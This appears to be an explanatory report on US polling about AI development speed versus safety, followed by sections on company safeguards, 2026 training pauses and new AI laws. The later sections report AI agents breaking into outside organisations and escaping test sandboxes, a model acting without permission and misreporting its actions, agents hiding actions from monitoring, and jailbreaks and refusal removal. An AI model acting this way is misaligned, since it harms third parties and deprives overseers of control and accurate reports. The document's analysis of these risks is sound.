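The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", but 54 per cent of Republicans said so too. Other polls in 2026 had similar results. Six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, as Bevan reports in *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026). In a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, 71 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

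Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may not want anything done about it, so Quinnipiac University asked what American AI companies should do and offered four answers. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 per cent chose one of the remaining two answers or had no opinion. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

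None of these questions mentioned a foreign rival, the reason politicians usually give for hurrying. When pollsters do mention one, most people still choose caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach that manages the risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran that poll together, which makes a partisan slant less likely.

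Two other polls help show whether mentioning a foreign rival changes people's answers. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 Axios and Harris poll that asked whether businesses should get AI right, even if that was slower, or move fast and risk mistakes. The question did not mention other countries. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked likely voters whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for safety. The introduction to that question mentioned foreign competitors.

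| Poll | Respondents | Chose care | Chose speed | Rival in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans | 77% | 23% | None |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% | About 20% | Countries like China |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 69% | 19% | Foreign competitors |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | 73% | 23% | The rest of the world |

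Roughly a fifth of respondents chose speed in every row, whether or not the question mentioned a rival. The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so they can't rule out a modest effect, but if mentioning China made many cautious people want to race, we would expect more support for speed in the questions that mention it.

Fear of rivals may matter more to older people. In the Axios and Harris poll, which didn't mention rivals, 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z. In the Fox News poll, which mentioned China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to choose speed. This compares only two polls, but it fits with how strongly older Americans feel about leading in AI.

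### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

In June 2026, 43 per cent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 per cent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

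An earlier survey got a more enthusiastic answer. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. The same share, 72 per cent, rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

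RAND's respondents could call leadership important without giving anything up for it, so their answers don't show that they want AI developed faster. Most people would probably also say it is important for their country to have the best surgeons in the world, but that wouldn't mean they wanted operations done faster. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as a highly important priority for the government, compared with eight in ten for human control of AI. One respondent, a teacher in Utah, said she couldn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it", the Los Angeles Times reports.

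In a September 2026 CBS News survey by YouGov, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop completely. Because both groups were majorities of the same sample, at least some respondents held both views.

Those views can be consistent, because people can want American AI to advance more slowly than it does now but still faster than Chinese AI. If, hypothetically, American AI advanced by 10 units a year and Chinese AI by 6, the United States could slow to 7 and still be faster.

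This doesn't help people who think China is already ahead in AI, as 36 per cent did in the Pew survey. Only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead, and a third weren't sure. People who think China is ahead and want to slow down have to hope that China will slow down too, perhaps under an agreement. There is some public support for working with other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 per cent wanted the United States to develop shared safety standards with them and 26 per cent didn't, even though the question included a warning that adversaries like China might carry on without restrictions.

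Others may want fast progress on some kinds of AI, such as those that help develop new medicines, and slow progress on others, such as agents that can break into computers. Some people have probably never considered the two wishes together.

The Reuters/Ipsos figures are a further sign that "safety first" and "slow down" are separate opinions. While 73 per cent of respondents put safety first, only 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, so at least 18 per cent put safety first without calling a slowdown good. Similarly, 23 per cent put staying ahead first, but only 13 per cent called a slowdown bad, so at least 10 per cent put staying ahead first without calling a slowdown bad. The group that clearly wants a race, meaning those who put staying ahead first and called a slowdown bad, is therefore at most 13 per cent of respondents.

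### What the alternatives do to the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would last until further research had shown that systems more powerful than today's would be safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred a set of required safety measures to the ban by 66 to 21. An advocate could therefore use the poll to report either that most voters want a ban or that most reject one.

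This probably also explains why Quinnipiac found 30 per cent support for stopping AI development while CBS found very little. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop development until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, which sounds like a pause with a clear end, whereas CBS asked about stopping completely.

Poll sponsors can choose alternatives that suit them, so it matters who paid for a poll. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Its first well-known poll, which YouGov ran in 2023, found that 72 per cent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this result with Altman's view that people in democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than the success of authoritarian governments.

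The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, sponsored a 2025 survey with Gallup. Only 15 per cent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares this with 1965, when nearly half thought the country was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. The 15 per cent figure measures confidence rather than whether people want to go faster, though it could easily be used to argue for trying harder.

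The public's preference for safety over speed doesn't seem to be an artifact of the AI Policy Institute's advocacy. The Institute's poll found 69% to 19% support for safety review over speed, and Reuters, which doesn't campaign on the subject, found 73% to 23% on a similar choice. The Institute's results on more unusual questions deserve more suspicion, because no neutral pollster has asked those questions.

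### Do people who fear bad actors favour speed?

Fear that a hostile government might build its own AI can be a reason to race, but fear of fraudsters or terrorists is more naturally a reason for caution. Faster progress gives them better tools sooner, so it makes sense to be careful about what companies release.

Voters seem quite receptive to that kind of caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a "careful controlled approach". The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Seventy-five per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred it, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Fear of bad actors was the reason for going slowly in this poll,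 but the wording favoured the careful option, since only that option promised protection from them.

Two years later the Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy. Seventy-one per cent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Seventy per cent supported cybersecurity rules to stop foreign governments from getting at American AI, after reading that the rules might slow development. These people were worried about enemies, but they wanted to secure the technology more than to speed up its development. The 71 per cent is harder to interpret, because someone who wants to race could also choose maintaining an advantage.

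A more direct test would be to compare people who fear human users most with people who fear AI agents most, and see which group wants more speed. Quinnipiac asked the same 1,202 people both questions. It reported the answers separately, but the totals still set a limit on how many of those who fear human users could want to race:

1. Since 77 per cent wanted companies to stop or slow down, 23 per cent gave some other answer or none.
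2. Suppose that every one of those 23 per cent was among the 52 per cent who were more concerned about humans using AI.
3. That would still leave 29 per cent of all adults who feared human users more and wanted to stop or slow down.
4. They would make up 29 of the 52, or about 56 per cent of the people who feared human users more.

This is the most extreme split the totals allow. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be 77 per cent. Sampling error could lower the minimum to around half, but most of this group would want something other than a slowdown or a stop only if the pattern of answers were very odd. The same calculation for the question about safety standards gives a minimum of 73 per cent in favour.

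So most people who fear bad actors more than the AI itself almost certainly don't want to race. The fear could still make them a little more willing to race, but we can't tell from the totals whether it does.

Differences between groups of Americans give some indirect evidence. In the Pew survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and older people were about twice as likely to do so as the youngest. If fear of bad actors drove this wish to lead, we would expect Republicans and older people to be more afraid of them. The Clearer Thinking study did not find that they were, though it was small and none of the concerns it covered was specifically about China. Still, the pattern suggests that something else accounts for much of the wish to lead.

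RAND concludes that people's worry about China leading in AI comes from their broader views of the country, not from fears about AI. It found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about China leading. If RAND is right, many people want to beat China at AI for much the same reason they would want to beat it at anything else.

Even people who work on threats from hostile states have doubts about racing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals, including some retired flag officers and former under secretaries. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The survey had 111 respondents, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and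 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute supported the work. The sample isn't representative of the profession, and "at or above" includes people who think the risk equals the level they would tolerate but doesn't exceed it.

Surveys abroad don't settle the matter either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds that people who see AI as a high risk are more in favour of regulating it, but it measures perceived risk in general, which could come from fear of bad actors or fear of the AI itself. It also finds that support for regulation is highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, a group that includes both of the supposed racers.

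### Does race language change people's minds?

Politicians who oppose regulation use race language as though it persuades the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

To find out whether such talk persuades the public, researchers need a *framing experiment*, in which randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of an issue and then answer the same questions. Because the groups are random, any large difference in their answers should come from the descriptions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019).

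The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then divided people at random into four groups:

- A control group read nothing more.
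- A second group read a short news article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- A third group read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- A fourth group read the same warning about war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

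All four groups then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on investment and the one on cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on one barely predicted their views on the other. The public seems to have wanted both to compete and to be careful since at least 2018.

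Neither the article about staying ahead of China nor the one with Hawking did much to change anyone's answers, but the article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Respondents answered on a scale, so this doesn't mean that 27 people in every hundred changed sides. The people who read Musk's warning were also somewhat more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, though the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for that group, which is still weak.

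The only message that had a clear effect reduced support for the race. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the Hawking article contained nearly the same warning and had no such effect. People may have found Musk more convincing on the subject, or one of the two results may have been partly due to chance.

A more important limitation for our purposes is that even the control group read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of a further argument about a race people had already heard of, not the effect of describing AI as a race. The nationalist article may have changed so little because the opening paragraph had already influenced people's views. Zhang and Dafoe also did not test whether people who feared bad actors responded differently, and their statement about investment concerned military AI, where people would more naturally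 think of matching a rival than they would with chatbots.

A 2018 survey by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, cited by the Center for the Governance of AI, suggests that rivals do affect opinion about military AI. Americans were divided over AI for warfare but supported it more if adversaries were developing it. That is close to the reasoning behind the build-it-first argument, though the survey question concerned weapons.

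Years of talk about an AI race don't seem to have made more of the public want faster development. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 8 per cent wanted to speed AI development up. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The questions were different, and the frightening news of summer 2026 may have cancelled out a shift towards racing. But Cruz and others may not need to persuade the public if they can persuade enough legislators.

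### How to find out

The easiest next step would be for Quinnipiac to break down its answers on pace by which danger people feared more. About 625 respondents feared the humans more and 397 feared the agents more, so a gap of roughly seven points or more between the groups' answers would be hard to attribute to chance. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the fear caused it, because the two groups might also differ in age, politics or opinion of China.

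To test whether fear of bad actors makes people want to race, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read stories that raise different fears. One group could read a true story about criminals using AI, another a story about a hostile government building it, a third an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and a fourth something unrelated. The researchers would check that each story had raised the intended fear, then ask everyone whether American companies should speed up, carry on, slow down or stop. For half of each group, the question would describe AI development as a race with China. For the other half, it would not.

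If 23 per cent of the unrelated-story group favoured speed, the study would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 28 per cent in another group. Testing whether race language strengthens the effect of a particular fear would take several times as many people.

The two stories about bad actors should be separate because they may have opposite effects. A story about a hostile government could make people want to hurry, while a story about criminals could make them want to slow down. If a survey combined them as "bad people with AI", the effects might cancel out.

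## What does each fear lead companies and governments to do?

A company that fears criminals will misuse its AI can control who uses it. That does little if the AI itself misbehaves, because a trustworthy customer can trigger the problem as easily as a criminal can. The company then has to change, monitor or restrict the AI.

The table sorts the main measures by the fear each one mostly addresses. A model's *weights*, mentioned in the table, are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

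| Measure | Fear it mainly answers | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Bad actors | Only approved users get the most dangerous capabilities | An approved user's AI does something nobody asked for |
| Checks on users | Bad actors | The company looks for suspicious accounts and closes them | A criminal opens a new account |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Bad actors | The model won't help with an attack | A user disguises the request |
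| Chip export controls | Bad actors, mainly hostile states | A rival government has less computing power | An AI built at home misbehaves |
| Tests of the model's own behaviour | The AI itself | Developers learn whether it cheats or exceeds its instructions | The model behaves differently outside the test |
| Outside evaluators | Mainly the AI itself | People from outside the company check its claims | The company limits what they can see |
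| Pauses in training | The AI itself | Staff have time to fix problems | Rivals carry on |
| Security against theft | Both | Thieves can't run the model without its safeguards, and an AI has more trouble copying itself out | An authorised user misuses the model |
| Incident reporting | Both | Other people learn of an attack or a runaway agent in time to protect themselves | Nobody notices the incident |

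Some of these measures serve more than one purpose. Outside evaluators, for instance, also look for ways that bad actors could get past a company's defences. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how British and American government evaluators tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The American team also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The team's demonstration attack worked about half the time. Checks on users wouldn't have prevented such an attack, because the user would have been the victim.

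Fear of a hostile state is a well-documented reason for export controls. When the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022, officials said China could use the chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chips, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Export controls can't stop an American AI agent from escaping a test in the United States, but they might still help indirectly against misaligned AI if they give American companies a longer lead and the companies use it to be careful.

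### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities, mainly because of what users might do with them. It also cancelled the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because of how the successor itself behaved.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

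On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. In expert-led tests, Astra found a way to run commands on a computer when the browser merely opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two ways such a model could do severe harm. A malicious person could use it for an attack, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI planned to restrict access to the advanced cyber capabilities, giving them first to a small group of testers and later to more people who defend computer systems.

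Everyone else would get a version that refuses such work. In OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration of why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. It also uses separate programs that look for abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

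Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access as soon as it can.

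On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and safety. An agent that gives up less readily gets more done, but it may also keep going when it should stop.

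Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to approved users wouldn't have solved this. A hospital's security engineer who has passed every check might ask the AI to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. The AI might then break into a supplier's system because that seems the easiest way in, and leave this out of its report. A more thorough background check wouldn't help, because the engineer never asked for the break-in. Having fewer users would mean fewer such incidents, and experts might notice them sooner, but these users would also have the version most capable of doing damage.

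Obedience wouldn't solve the problem of misuse either, since an AI that stays exactly within a criminal's instructions is a better accomplice.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised behaviour before releasing it. In simulations based on the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a software supplier. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Both results may be right, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI tested for a mistake it already knew about, and a model that avoids that mistake may still make others.

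OpenAI's formal thresholds were less suited to this kind of problem. In 2025 they covered biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI put undermining safeguards, deliberate underperformance and self-replication in a separate group of risks it was still researching. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because of how it behaved, rather than because it had become too capable.

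Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, and expanded its monitoring, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### Should companies publish their models?

A company can restrict access to a model only while it keeps the weights private. Some companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download, run and change these *open-weight* models.

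Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them spreads power. If thousands of organisations have their own copies, no company can cut them all off and no government can easily monopolise the technology. Outside researchers can also examine the model directly, which might help them find the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. Smaller companies can build on the model without paying a competitor for permission.

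Opponents reply that publishing a model's weights removes most of its safeguards. Astra's refusals are part of the model, but the abuse-detection programs and account checks are outside it. A person who downloaded the weights of a similar model could run it without those protections and train the refusals away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues trained the refusals out of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Meta couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

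How much publishing a model helps a criminal depends on what the criminal could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure this *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines and closed models. This test is sensible, but its result changes as models improve. A model that writes slightly better fraudulent emails adds little risk, while one that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems might add a great deal.

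Restrictions on the best closed models may also work only for a while. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports an estimate by David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He puts the institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If open models' hacking skills lag by the same amount, restricting Astra gives defenders about six months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something similar. The delay is useful if defenders have access to Astra and use the time.

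Fear of bad actors can support either side of the dispute over publishing a model's weights. People who mainly fear a dictator or a monopoly have a reason to want the weights published, while people who mainly fear terrorists have a reason to want them kept secret. Fear of the AI itself can also support either side. Publication lets more researchers look for misalignment, but if they find it, nobody can switch off every copy.

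### What competition does to safety promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone falls behind without stopping its rivals. But a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. If several companies adopt the same condition, none of them has to stop unless it is well ahead.

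OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it promises to say so publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Written promises can still make a difference. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI did slow down and paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

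Mowshowitz worries that companies will treat mandatory safety documents as paperwork. He points out on thezvi that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy but wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI law. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use. But having two documents doesn't prove that a company is insincere about either, since it may want its own policy to cover more than the law does.

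### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. Some of the pauses involved *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, which is how the boat learned to go round in circles.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's cyber capabilities | The general pause after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
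| OpenAI, September | Training and other work with its most capable models | A research model gained internet access | 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The main initial training of its next model | Better alignment and protection of the weights | January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

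OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the summer pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the extra precautions caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used for the activity it covered.

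The new precautions didn't prevent the incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions during a training run and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had to pause activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If those rules covered this run, staff stopped it about two hours late.

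During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

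Anthropic's delay in November was different because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The delay also addresses both fears, since protecting the weights keeps the model away from thieves and better alignment makes it less likely to misbehave. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January 2027, continued smaller research projects, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

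It is less clear that rivals slowed down in response. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September, but that is much easier than delaying a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer, though each had its own incidents to deal with. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and advertised that it outperformed Anthropic's best model on professional tasks at a fraction of the cost. When Anthropic announced its delay 13 days later, OpenAI's leaders replied with policy proposals.

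Some observers credited the summer pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. The letter may have helped, but the companies had just seen their own agents break into other organisations, which gave them a separate reason to pause.

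An agreement to slow down could also create legal and competitive problems. WKAR reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI development. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a private agreement would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most money and computing power.

His objection applies to a freeze on everyone, but not to a leader that slows down alone. If Anthropic paused for six weeks, a company six months behind could close about a quarter of the gap, whereas the gap would stay the same if both paused. A limit on only the most capable models would avoid much of the harm to smaller companies, at least until they caught up.

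Other critics think the pauses are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would accept part of the build-it-first argument as a fallback and resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

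### Which fear do the new rules address?

The main new laws address both fears. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risks must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's voluntary code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The weapons and cyberattack risks are largely about bad actors, loss of control is about the AI itself, and manipulation could be either.

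California's SB 53, passed in 2025, separates the dangers more explicitly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- A model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
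- A model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons danger requires a malicious person. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Both laws impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the work of complying.

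A rule that applies only when a company releases a model can protect people from customers who misuse it, but would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which escaped during testing. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. He also wants authorities to be able to stop training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

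His most distinctive proposal is a law requiring companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, so that people can study the new model first. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than anyone can check it, and would do little about criminals who use chatbots. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants the law to require. The difference probably reflects how much a company in a race is willing to do alone.

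It is harder to tell which fear lies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could check for weak protection against misuse, dangerous behaviour by the AI, or misconduct by the company's leaders. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

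Fear of rogue AI may have played a part in the accord. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei called for outside evaluators, during a run of disclosures about agents escaping from tests. But this is an inference from the timing, and Trump was still arguing against a slowdown when he signed. The influence of public opinion is also uncertain. A large majority of Americans want mandatory safety standards, and the accord provided an outside auditor but didn't make the standards mandatory.
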